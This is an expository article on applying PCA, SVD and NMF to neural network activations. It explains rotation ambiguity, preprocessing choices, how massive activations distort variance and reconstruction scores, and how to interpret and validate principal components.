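# PCA, SVD and NMF for finding interpretable directions in neural network activations

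## What it means to decompose a network's activations

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes on another list. To find out what a trained network has learned, a person can record these lists and look for structure in them. Principal component analysis (PCA), singular value decomposition (SVD) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) are general statistical methods for finding such structure. Each rewrites a large table of numbers as combinations of a modest number of recurring patterns. Their use on networks goes back at least to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman ran PCA on the internal states of a small recurrent network to follow how those states changed as the network processed a sentence word by word (recounted in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

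An activation is the number that one neuron outputs on one input. The activations of a whole layer on one input form a vector, a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. Stacking the vectors from n inputs gives the activation matrix X, with n rows (one per sample) and d columns (one per neuron). In a language model, a sample is usually a token (a word or a piece of one), while in an image network it is a patch of the picture. Image networks run the same detectors at every position, so a layer's activations on one picture fill a three-dimensional block, with two axes for position and a third for the detector. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on interfaces for looking inside an image classifier called GoogLeNet, flattens that block into a matrix of positions by detectors and then factorises it, partly because tens of thousands of neurons are more than anyone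 can read and even the few hundred detectors can overwhelm a user.

### Neurons, directions and features

Reading X column by column, giving each neuron a label, often fails because many neurons are polysemantic. They respond to several unrelated things, so a high activation doesn't show which of them was present. For example, *Zoom In* (2020) describes a neuron in a vision network that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models have such neurons too. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects several findings of this kind, including a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues that identified an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron in a small language model.

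Individual neurons can still be good units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that would reproduce how the language model Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They first used the MLP activations, which are the outputs of the hidden neurons in the model's feed-forward layers. About 200 of these neurons almost fully reproduced the choice with all the others held at their average values. When they used the coordinates of the feed-forward layers' final output instead, they needed roughly a hundred times as many units. They suggest this is because the model applies a non-linear function to each hidden neuron separately, which makes those axes special. The result concerns a narrow grammatical task, and a neuron that matters for verb agreement may respond to other things in other contexts.

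The usual alternative to a neuron is a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions across neurons, such as two parts of neuron 1 to one part of neuron 2. A basis is a set of directions from which every vector in the space can be built in exactly one way. The neuron axes form one of infinitely many bases, and in some parts of a network there is no reason to prefer them to any other. The standard example is the residual stream of a transformer, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

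A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Hebrew, whether or not any method has found it. Researchers decompose activations in the hope that features correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis and regard it as a useful approximation with known exceptions. The same post on polysemanticity offers one piece of evidence for it, which is that Gurnee and colleagues (2023) recovered concepts cleanly from combinations of a few neurons that were individually polysemantic.

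There may also be more features than neurons. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, decomposes a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 separate features, for things like DNA sequences, legal language and nutrition statements. Superposition would explain why neurons are polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis.

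Researchers built the sparse autoencoder (SAE) with superposition in mind. It is a small network trained to reconstruct each activation vector from a few active directions out of a large learned set. The largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), trained on a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million directions, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The paper calls the learned directions "features", a common usage that gives what a method returns the same name as what a network represents. Using "component" for a direction that a decomposition returns avoids this ambiguity.

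### One fit, many factorisations

PCA, SVD and NMF share one form:

X ≈ CD

Here C has n rows and k columns, and D has k rows and d columns. Each row of D is a component, written as a pattern across the d neurons. Each entry of C is a coefficient, the amount of one component in one sample. Written out for sample i, the formula is

xᵢ ≈ cᵢ₁d₁ + cᵢ₂d₂ + … + cᵢₖdₖ

where d₁ to dₖ are the rows of D. (PCA subtracts the average row from X first. SVD returns three matrices, and multiplying the first two together gives C.) The number k is the rank, and the person running the method usually chooses it, well below d.

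A reader needs both D, which identifies the neurons that rise and fall together, and C, which identifies the samples in which that happens. In practice, most interpretation starts with C, where researchers sort one column, look at the top twenty inputs, and guess what they have in common.

The natural measure of success is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between X and CD. It has a serious weakness. Take any invertible k by k matrix R. Since RR⁻¹ is the identity matrix,

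CD = C(RR⁻¹)D = (CR)(R⁻¹D)

So replacing the coefficients C with CR and the components D with R⁻¹D leaves their product, and therefore the error, unchanged. People call this the rotation ambiguity, although R may stretch and shear as well as rotate. The error can determine which k-dimensional subspace of activation space the components span, but not which k directions within it a person should look at.

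Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, explain that in practice a factorization may return mixtures of the true patterns. They compare two ways of extracting five topics from 1,683 news articles. A standard topic model without a uniqueness guarantee spread the vocabulary of the 1998 White House scandal over several topics. A method designed to have such a guarantee produced separate topics for the scandal, a strike at General Motors, a space shuttle mission, a basketball final and a school shooting. This example illustrates the risk of mixing, but a single comparison between two quite different methods can't establish how large that risk is.

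A factorisation is never completely unique. Doubling a component and halving its coefficients leaves the reconstructed activations unchanged, and so does reordering the components. Fu and colleagues call a factorisation identifiable when it is unique except for reordering and rescaling.

### Two neurons, two features

Suppose, for example, that a layer has two neurons and that the network represents two features in it, with directions f1 = (2,1) and f2 = (1,2). Four samples each contain one feature, at strength 1 or 2.

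| Sample | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Amount of f1 | Amount of f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The two neuron columns are X, the only input to the decomposition. The last two columns are the true C, and the rows of the true D are f1 and f2. Both neurons are polysemantic. For example, neuron 1 outputs 2 on sample 1, where f1 is present, and on sample 4, where f2 is present at double strength, so its activation alone cannot distinguish the two cases. There is no superposition, since two features fit into two dimensions, but the features overlap because their directions are about 37 degrees apart, not orthogonal.

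The true factorisation fits X exactly, but so do others. If R has rows (1,2) and (0,1), the components become (0,−3) and (1,2), and the coefficients of sample 1 become 1 and 2, which gives (0,−3) + 2(1,2) = (2,1). The first of these components is a pattern in which neuron 1 is zero and neuron 2 is negative, and nothing like it occurs in the data. If R is D itself, the components are (1,0) and (0,1) and the coefficients are the original activations, so the decomposition just returns the two original neurons.

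Each method therefore needs a criterion besides fit to choose a decomposition. PCA requires orthogonal components and orders them by how much variance each explains. NMF requires all entries of C and D to be nonnegative. SAEs and other sparse methods favour solutions in which each sample has only a few nonzero coefficients. Barez and colleagues' comparison presents these criteria as assumptions about the network: that features lie along the directions of greatest variance (PCA), that they are parts that add up (NMF), or that they are linear and only a few are present at a time (SAEs).

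A rule can narrow the possible decompositions and still leave more than one. With non-negative coefficients, every sample must lie inside the cone that the components span, but Fu and colleagues point out that many different cones enclose the samples when they are not spread widely enough. Sparsity also guarantees a unique factorisation only under certain conditions. *Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2021) derives some for exact factorisations, including the case where one already knows which entries of the two factors may be nonzero. A rule can also select a single decomposition that does not match the network's features. PCA's components are unique, apart from their signs, whenever the variances along them differ, even if none of the network's features are at right angles.

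Which of these methods, given only the four rows of X, returns f1 and f2?

### Three different goals

Asking the question assumes that a person wants f1 and f2. People decompose activations for at least three reasons, and a factorisation that works well for one may work badly for another.

The simplest use of a decomposition is compression. A matrix of 100,000 samples by 4,096 neurons holds about 410 million numbers, while C and D at rank 50 hold about 5.2 million between them. The compression works if their product is close enough to X. The rotation ambiguity is harmless here because nobody needs to interpret the components.

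Describing the activations to a person is harder, and can make the description less accurate. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* found that NMF represented activations less efficiently than factorisation without the sign constraint, but preferred it because the resulting groups of neurons seemed more independent and more meaningful. It reports this from experience and gives no measurement. Templeton and colleagues similarly caution that the quantity SAEs are trained to minimise, a mixture of reconstruction error and a penalty on active directions, is only a proxy for finding interpretable features. What to factorise also depends on the purpose of the description. The article on GoogLeNet suggests factorising activations to show what the network detected, and gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes, to show what would alter its behaviour.

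The most ambitious goal is to find the units the network computes with. The post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, separates "features of the activations", which give the shortest description of the numbers in X, from "features of the model", which give the simplest account of how one layer's results feed into the next. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape independently. A sparse method with four components will tend to return the four kinds of object, because then only one component is active per sample, whereas describing a sample by colour and shape would require two. The four components would be clear to a person, but they would be the wrong units for following the computation, which uses colour and shape separately.

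Another of the post's examples bears more directly on PCA. A layer of ten neurons computes an approximation to x², and the next layer reads a single direction in their ten-dimensional space. The activations also vary along the nine perpendicular directions, but that variation has no effect on the output. The next layer's weights determine which direction it reads, and X doesn't contain that information. PCA on the ten neurons will return components ordered by variance, and probably none of them will be the x² direction.

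Both examples are thought experiments, so they show that the goals can diverge but not how often this happens in trained networks. The post proposes using gradients, weights, or several layers at once, rather than relying on one layer's activations. Similarly, Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant as well as predictive, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. Testing this requires intervening on the model, even when C and D give a small error and have neat labels.

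## Building the activation matrix

The two-neuron example started from a finished matrix. With a real network, you first have to choose a layer, decide what each row represents, collect inputs and perhaps rescale the numbers. These choices can change the components a great deal. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of the variance lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which centred activations vary most, throughout Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 layers. PC1 accounted for 5% of the variance where tokens enter the network, 93% after the fourth layer and 6% after the final normalisation step. In copies of the model with random, untrained weights, it accounted for about 4 to 5% everywhere, so training produces the peak.

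### Where to read

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings information to each token from other tokens, and the feed-forward part, or MLP, then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, which you can record between layers. You can instead record the MLP activations, which show one layer's computation, or the attention output, which shows what one layer moved between tokens. In a convolutional image network, the usual choice is the channels, the outputs of a layer's detectors.

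MLP activations have a natural set of axes because the network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1,−1) into (1,0). Rotating (1,−1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41,0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1,−1) instead of (1,0). Applying ReLU along rotated axes would therefore change what the network computes. This is a reason to expect some features to line up with neurons, though it doesn't guarantee it. The same reasoning applies to convolutional channels.

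Layers mostly read from and write to the residual stream by matrix multiplication, which doesn't favour any particular coordinate axes. If every layer rotated what it wrote by the same matrix Q and reversed the rotation before reading, every recorded vector would be different but the network's outputs would be identical. Real residual streams can still favour particular axes, for two reasons. Some normalisation steps subtract the average across coordinates, which singles out one direction, and Adam, a popular training algorithm, scales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

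Attention output is an intermediate case. Attention usually runs as several parallel heads, and each head has its own block of coordinates before the layer combines their results. The boundaries between blocks are meaningful, but the axes within a block are arbitrary, as in the residual stream.

Rotating the data by a rotation matrix Q rotates the PCA and SVD components but leaves the coefficients and the error unchanged, because if X ≈ CD, then XQ ≈ C(DQ). NMF, however, depends on the choice of axes because it requires individual entries to be non-negative. Rotating the two-neuron example by 45 degrees turns sample 1 from (2,1) into (0.71,2.12) and sample 3 from (1,2) into (−0.71,2.12). Sample 3 now has a negative entry, so an exact non-negative factorisation is no longer possible.

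### What becomes a row

For image networks, *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) treats each position as a sample, as the article on GoogLeNet did. With 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels, one image gives a matrix of 196 rows and 512 columns, and five images stacked together give 980 rows. In general, n images with h by w positions and c channels give n·h·w rows and c columns. The images can differ in size because size affects only the number of rows.

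After this flattening, the factorisation ignores which patches were neighbours, because shuffling the rows of X shuffles the rows of C and leaves the components unchanged. The row order is still worth recording, because it lets a person reshape a column of C into one 14 by 14 map per image and see where the component occurs.

The activation matrix for a language model usually has one row per token. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which M sequences of L tokens give M·L rows and each point in the residual stream has its own matrix. A token's vector reflects its context, so the same word can produce many different rows.

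A narrower question may call for fewer rows. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) studied how the language model Gemma 3 4B classifies contradictions and paradoxes, and kept only the last token of each of 85 prompts, which isolates the model's state just before it answers. But 85 centred rows span at most 84 dimensions, so PCA can find at most 84 components with nonzero variance in the model's 2,560-dimensional residual stream, regardless of what the model represents. By comparison, Delisle and Tan collected five million tokens of Wikipedia text for each model.

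The mix of inputs matters because PCA ranks directions by variance. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length s to a fraction p of the samples and nothing to the rest. The variance it contributes along its own direction is

p(1 − p)s²

A feature of strength s contributes 0.25s² to the variance if it is present in half the samples, but only about 0.01s², or 25 times less, if it is present in 1% of them. If the network represents whether text is in Hebrew, that feature will rank low in a collection with very little Hebrew, and adding Hebrew pages will raise it without any change to the network. The inputs therefore need to include the contrasts the researcher wants to study.

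A very rare feature can still dominate the variance if s is large enough, and this happens very often in language models.

### Rogue dimensions and massive activations

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) describe this problem in *All Bark and No Bite*, a study of four early transformers (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). They compared tokens using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In the later layers, between one and five of the 768 dimensions, which they called rogue dimensions, dominated the result. One in XLNet's final layer had an average value of 180, while the other dimensions averaged close to zero. Similarities computed without that dimension explained less than 3% of the variation in the original similarities. Rogue dimensions responded especially strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

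Larger models have even more extreme values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single value that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median size in its layer. LLaMA2-7B had at most four among about 40,000 activations on a short input. The largest was around 2,600, while the median was 0.2. All were in the same two residual stream dimensions, on the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly in an early layer and stayed nearly constant until close to the last layer.

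The model depends on these four numbers, although they contain almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero, accuracy on a set of question-answering tasks fell from 69% to 37%, and the model could no longer predict ordinary text. Setting them to their average values instead made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that massive activations work as constants, and show that later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that hold them.

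This seems to conflict with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that removing the dominant dimensions from the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predictions. The results probably differ because Sun and colleagues changed the values where they first appear, before most of the network's computation, while Timkey and van Schijndel intervened close to the output, where little computation remained. The two teams also changed different objects, since a rogue dimension is a whole column of X and a massive activation is a single entry.

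Newer models also have massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces those in Qwen3-4B to one layer that amplifies the first token far more than the others. The residual stream then carries the large values forward. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports an attempt to prevent them by splitting the residual stream in two and protecting the half that produces the output, but models with 160 million and 290 million parameters still developed the outliers in the protected half. Sun and colleagues had more success by adding explicit bias terms to attention, but most models that someone might want to decompose don't have these terms.

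In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest activation values average about 2,557 and −1,507, which puts the first token a distance s of about 2,970 from ordinary tokens. If each text has 128 tokens, the fraction p of first tokens is 1/128, and this separation contributes a variance of p(1 − p)s², or about 68,000. If the remaining activations have a standard deviation of about 0.5 in each of 4,096 dimensions, they contribute about 1,000. By this rough estimate, PC1 would hold more than 98% of the variance and would mostly distinguish first tokens from all the others.

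### How PC1 hides reconstruction error

Delisle and Tan measured this dominance in ten models (GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two Llama 3.1 models, two Gemma 2 models and Qwen-2.5-7B). In the middle layers, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. They then examined how this affects the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the usual score for a reconstruction. FVU is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total squared deviation from the mean.

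Let w1 be PC1's share of the variance. Errors along PC1 and errors perpendicular to it add up separately, so

FVU(total) = w1 × FVU(along PC1) + (1 − w1) × FVU(outside PC1)

A direction with such enormous variance is easy to reconstruct, and the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained made almost no error along it. Dropping the first term gives

FVU(outside PC1) / FVU(total) ≈ 1 / (1 − w1)

If PC1 holds 90% of the variance, the reported score understates the error in everything else by a factor of 10. If it holds 99%, the factor is 100. The approximation was within 0.2% of the measured ratio in all nine models for which they report it. Five of the nine show the range:

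| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance unexplained | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.92% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The SAE for Qwen explains 99.96% of the variance but misses a third of the variation outside a single direction. For PCA, the formula is exact on the data used for fitting, because any PCA that includes PC1 makes no error along it. One component would explain 99.9% of the variance in Qwen's middle layer but describe nothing about the activations outside its own direction.

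PC1 also makes SAEs less reproducible. An SAE can reconstruct it from one direction that points along it, or from several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. Different training runs learn different sets of directions. Delisle and Tan ranked the SAE directions for GPT-2 by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. Of the top 50 in one run, about 47 had no close match in another, compared with about 27 of a random 50. When they removed PC1 before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, the number of top-50 directions without a match fell to about 14.

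A model's predictions can depend heavily on PC1, so treating it as noise would be a mistake. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 coefficient with the overall average and measured the model's prediction loss, which is lower when predictions are better. In Llama-3.1-8B the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61, while removing a random direction had no visible effect. Using the average for the token's position instead left the loss at 2.60, so in this model the useful part of the coefficient depends almost entirely on position. In Qwen, using the position average still raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so the useful part also depends on something other than position.

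The content that most people look for is outside PC1. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers to recognise the sentiment, topic and emotion of texts from Qwen's activations. The classifiers averaged 86% accuracy with or without PC1, and 39% from PC1 alone, only a little better than guessing.

### Which tokens to leave out

Many massive activations occur on the first token, so dropping that token's row from every text greatly reduces PC1's share in some models, but not in all. The share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. It barely changed in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it was still 99.7%, and it stayed above 90% in Pythia-1.4B.

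Even the Llama result depends on whether the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, adds its usual special marker at the start. When Delisle and Tan turned this marker off, dropping the first token reduced PC1's share only from 98% to 91%. In Gemma-2-2B, dropping the first position left PC1 with 67%, while excluding all special tokens left it with 15%.

Text length can also greatly change the PCA spectrum for the same layer of the same model, probably because the outliers cluster near the beginning of a text and make up a smaller fraction of a long one. In the middle of Pythia-160M, PC1's share of the variance was 88% for passages of 128 tokens but 33% when Delisle and Tan packed text into passages of 2,049.

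### Centring, normalising and whitening

Centring subtracts the average row from X, so that each column averages zero. PCA includes this step. Without it, the first component often points towards the average activation instead of along the main variation. In the two-neuron example, centring changes which component comes first. Centring also creates negative entries, which NMF does not allow.

Subtracting the average does not remove outliers that occur in only a few rows. Timkey and van Schijndel tested several kinds of preprocessing by measuring how well each model's word similarities matched human judgements afterwards. Centring helped in most layers, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also had very high variance. Standardising, which centres each column and divides it by its standard deviation, worked best overall and failed only in the early layers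 of BERT. Removing the top seven principal components usually helped too, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. For RoBERTa, removing only one worked better.

These results concern word similarity, and they don't show that standardising gives more interpretable components. Standardising also has drawbacks for interpretability. It gives a neuron that barely activates the same variance as a highly active one. In the residual stream, it rescales along axes that may be arbitrary, so the PCA results depend on the choice of axes, unlike those of ordinary PCA.

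Another option is to divide each row by its norm, the length of the vector. This removes differences in scale between tokens, along with any information those differences carry. Whitening rotates the data onto its principal components and divides each by its standard deviation, which gives every direction the same variance. PCA picks out directions by their variance, so whitening is only useful before other methods. When Delisle and Tan whitened Qwen's activations before training an SAE, error outside PC1 fell by 39%, but total error rose to 2.4 times what it had been. The better choice depends on whether the goal is to describe the content or to feed the reconstruction back into the model.

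Filtering out high-norm rows involves the same tradeoff. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE for GPT-2 without rows whose norms exceeded ten times the median. It reconstructed ordinary tokens about as well as an SAE trained with PC1 removed. But when they ran GPT-2 on the filtered SAE's reconstructions of all tokens, the loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE. A decomposition fitted without the outliers can therefore describe ordinary tokens, but its reconstructions should not replace the outliers' activations in a running model.

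### Checks before interpreting components

A histogram of the row norms is the quickest way to find these problems. If a few rows have much larger norms than the rest, it helps to look up their tokens and positions. These rows usually come from first tokens, special markers, full stops or line breaks.

The next step is to correlate each sample's PC1 coefficient with its row norm. Lee did this for layer 12 of Gemma 3 4B, where PC1 accounted for 92.2% of the variance, and found a correlation of 0.99995. When Lee divided each row by its norm and refitted the PCA, PC1's share fell to 26.1%. A scatter plot of the original components would therefore have shown mostly vector lengths, and little about how the model represents contradiction or paradox. Every row came from the end of a prompt, so dropping first tokens could not have revealed the problem.

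If the matrix includes first tokens, a person can refit without them, then without special tokens, and note whether the tokeniser added a start marker. If PC1 still dominates, as in Qwen, the remaining options are to filter rows by norm or to subtract each row's PC1 component. In PCA, subtracting it only makes the old second component the first. Removing rows can change all the components, because the outliers no longer fix a direction to which the others must be orthogonal. For SAEs, subtracting PC1 does change what the method learns. For NMF, it generally introduces negative entries, so removing rows is safer.

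Researchers should report any reconstruction score both for all the variance and for the variance outside the first principal component (PC1), along with PC1's share of the variance and which tokens were included.

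## Running PCA on activations

PCA replaces each activation vector with its projection onto a few perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues credit the method to Karl Pearson (1901) and Harold Hotelling (1933). Pearson wanted the line or plane that passes closest to a set of points. Hotelling arrived at the same directions by looking for a few new variables that would account for most of the variance in many old ones.

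### Greatest variance and least error

Let Z be the centred activation matrix. Take one row z and a direction v of length 1. The coefficient of v in that sample is the dot product z·v, and by Pythagoras' theorem

‖z‖² = (z·v)² + ‖z − (z·v)v‖²

The left side is the squared length of the sample, which does not depend on v. The first term on the right is the squared coefficient, and the second is the squared error left after reconstructing the sample from v alone. Summed over all samples, the first term is n times the variance along v. Choosing a direction with more variance therefore increases this sum and reduces the total squared error by the same amount.

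To find the best direction, write the sum of squared coefficients as vᵀSv, where S = ZᵀZ is a d by d matrix. (Dividing S by n gives the covariance matrix.) The length of v has to stay fixed, since doubling v would quadruple the sum. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition vᵀv = 1, the derivative is zero when

Sv = λv

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the stretch factor. For PCA, the matrix is XᵀX, where each row of X is an activation vector with the mean subtracted. Multiplying both sides of XᵀXv = λv by vᵀ, where v has length 1, shows that the squared coefficients of the activations along v sum to λ. The first principal component (PC1) is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The best direction at right angles to PC1 is the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue, and so on. Adding a component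 leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so a person can run PCA once and decide later how many components to keep.

Software usually computes the SVD of Z and never forms S. The SVD writes a matrix as

Z = UΣVᵀ

where the columns of U and of V have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Substituting this into ZᵀZ gives S = VΣ²Vᵀ. The columns of V are therefore the eigenvectors of S, and each eigenvalue is a squared singular value. In the notation X ≈ CD, the rows of D are the first k columns of V, and C is the first k columns of UΣ, with the average row added back at the end.

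The Eckart–Young theorem says that no matrix of rank k or less comes closer to Z, in squared error, than the one that keeps the k largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. The remaining error is σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …, the sum of the squared singular values left out. To see why, suppose someone projects the data onto a different k-dimensional subspace. The projection captures a total squared size of

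p₁σ₁² + p₂σ₂² + …

where pᵢ is the fraction of the i-th column of V, in squared length, that lies inside the subspace. No pᵢ can exceed 1, and together they add up to k. The total is largest when the first k of them equal 1 and the others equal 0, which means choosing the subspace that the first k columns of V span.

PCA is mathematically guaranteed to have the lowest squared error of any method with k components, whatever the network's features look like, so its good fit is not evidence that the components match those features. An SAE that uses only 50 directions per sample can have a lower error than a rank-50 PCA, because it picks those directions from a much larger set and its reconstructions across all samples can span more than 50 dimensions.

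### The two-neuron example

The four samples in the earlier example were (2,1), (4,2), (1,2) and (2,4), and the true features were f1 = (2,1) and f2 = (1,2). Without centring, XᵀX has rows (25,20) and (20,25). Its eigenvalues are 45, along (1,1)/√2, and 5, along (1,−1)/√2. The first component of the uncentred SVD accounts for 90% of the data's total squared length and points in the direction of the average activation.

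That average is (2.25,2.25). After centring, ZᵀZ has rows (4.75,−0.25) and (−0.25,4.75), with eigenvalues 5.0 along (1,−1)/√2 and 4.5 along (1,1)/√2. Most of the size along (1,1) came from the average, so subtracting it reverses the order of the components. PC1 now holds only 53% of the variance. The coefficients are:

| Sample | Content | PC1 coefficient | PC2 coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f1 at strength 1 | 0.71 | −1.06 |
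| 2 | f1 at strength 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| 3 | f2 at strength 1 | −0.71 | −1.06 |
| 4 | f2 at strength 2 | −1.41 | 1.06 |

Both components are easy to label. PC1 separates samples with f1 from samples with f2, and PC2 separates strong samples from weak ones. These labels are accurate and the two components reconstruct the data perfectly, but neither is f1 or f2. PC1 is proportional to f1 − f2, and PC2 to f1 + f2. More data would not help PCA recover f1 and f2, because the two are 37 degrees apart and PCA's components are always at right angles to each other.

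### Signs and near-equal eigenvalues

PCA removes most of the rotation ambiguity by requiring orthogonal components of length 1 whose coefficients are uncorrelated. It doesn't fix the sign, because if v is an eigenvector then so is −v, and two runs of the same software may return opposite ones. Anyone adding a component to a model's activations therefore has to choose its sign. *EasySteer* (2025), which presents software for steering language models, chooses the sign by projecting positive and negative examples onto the component and reversing it if the positive examples have the lower average.

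Close eigenvalues cause a more serious problem. If two eigenvalues are exactly equal, every pair of perpendicular directions in the plane of their components is equally valid, so the software's choice is arbitrary. If they are nearly equal, the components are unique, but a small change to the data can alter them drastically.

The two-neuron example has this problem, since its eigenvalues are 5.0 and 4.5. If sample 1 occurs twice, making five rows, ZᵀZ has rows (4.8, 0) and (0, 6), so PC1 is (0, 1), which is neuron 2, and PC2 is neuron 1. Repeating one sample has turned both components by 45 degrees, and the labels "f1 versus f2" and "strong versus weak" no longer apply. The first component of the uncentred SVD, whose eigenvalues were 45 and 5, turns by only about 2 degrees.

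In general, if a small change E is added to S, component i turns towards component j by an angle (in radians) of roughly

vⱼᵀEvᵢ / (λᵢ − λⱼ)

The gap between the eigenvalues is in the denominator, so it matters as much as the size of the change. PCA spectra often have a few large eigenvalues followed by a long tail of similar ones. Interpreting components in the tail one at a time is unwise, but the space that a group of them spans may still be stable. A simple test is to fit PCA to two random halves of the samples and compare the components, ignoring their signs. If components 5 and 6 differ between the halves but span the same plane, the plane is interpretable but the individual components are not.

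### How many components to keep

Many researchers keep enough components to reach a fixed share of the variance. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) report how many components this takes for the characters that a chat model can play. They prompted three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to act as 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and collected 1,200 responses for each. Another language model judged how fully each response was in character, and the researchers discarded those that were not in character at all. They then averaged the residual stream in a middle layer over all tokens in the remaining responses. Each character became one row of the matrix, or two if the model was sometimes fully in character and sometimes only partly. Averaging over the response also excluded the first token of the prompt, which often has massive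 activations.

The three matrices had between 377 and 463 rows. Reaching 70% of the variance took 4 components for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. These are small numbers for models with thousands of residual stream dimensions, but the 70% threshold is arbitrary and the percentages apply only to these averaged rows. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the persona components accounted for 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the responses' content and syntax.

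Another approach is to plot the eigenvalues in descending order and keep the components before the curve flattens, or those whose eigenvalues exceed the ones from a copy of X in which each column has been shuffled separately. Shuffling destroys the relationships between neurons, so the shuffled copy shows how large an eigenvalue can become by chance. Both rules count the components that stand out, which may not be the number that matter for a given purpose.

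If the analysis has a specific purpose, the number of components to keep, k, can be chosen to suit it. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares the similarities between images inside a network with human similarity judgements. To locate the directions responsible for the agreement, the researchers rebuilt a layer's activations from the top k components and repeated the comparison for each of 17 values of k from 1 to 50. Anyone who picks the best k this way should then test it on other data, because the best of 17 scores is likely to be partly luck.

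### Reading a component

The usual first step is to sort the samples by their coefficient and look at both ends. In the two-neuron example, the bottom of PC1 contains samples with f2, so someone who looked only at the top would conclude that PC1 detects f1. Looking at samples from the middle helps too. A coefficient of zero means the sample is average along that component, not that something is absent.

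Lu and colleagues sorted the characters by their cosine similarity to each component. In Llama, one end of PC1 had the ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard, and the other had the interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The lists for Gemma and Qwen were similar, and the researchers concluded that PC1 measures how closely a character resembles the model's usual Assistant persona. PC2 in Qwen and Llama ran from the swarm and the hive to the teenager and the procrastinator, and the researchers described this range as collective to individual. They put question marks after their labels for PC3.

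They then tested the label for PC1. If PC1 measures similarity to the Assistant, the model's default responses, given without any role, should lie at one end. On a scale from the lowest-scoring character to the highest, the default responses were 3% from the end of PC1, but at least 27% from either end of each of the other top ten components. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible list of characters, because it confirms a prediction made from the label about where new activations would fall.

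The neurons of Llama and Qwen do not correspond, so their components cannot be compared directly. Lu and colleagues instead compared how the characters were arranged along each component. The correlation for PC1 was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For PC2 it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 for pairs that included Gemma, and for PC3 it was 0.56 even between Qwen and Llama. The models may differ in what their later components represent, but near-equal eigenvalues would also make those components agree less. Comparing the spaces that several components span would help distinguish the two explanations.

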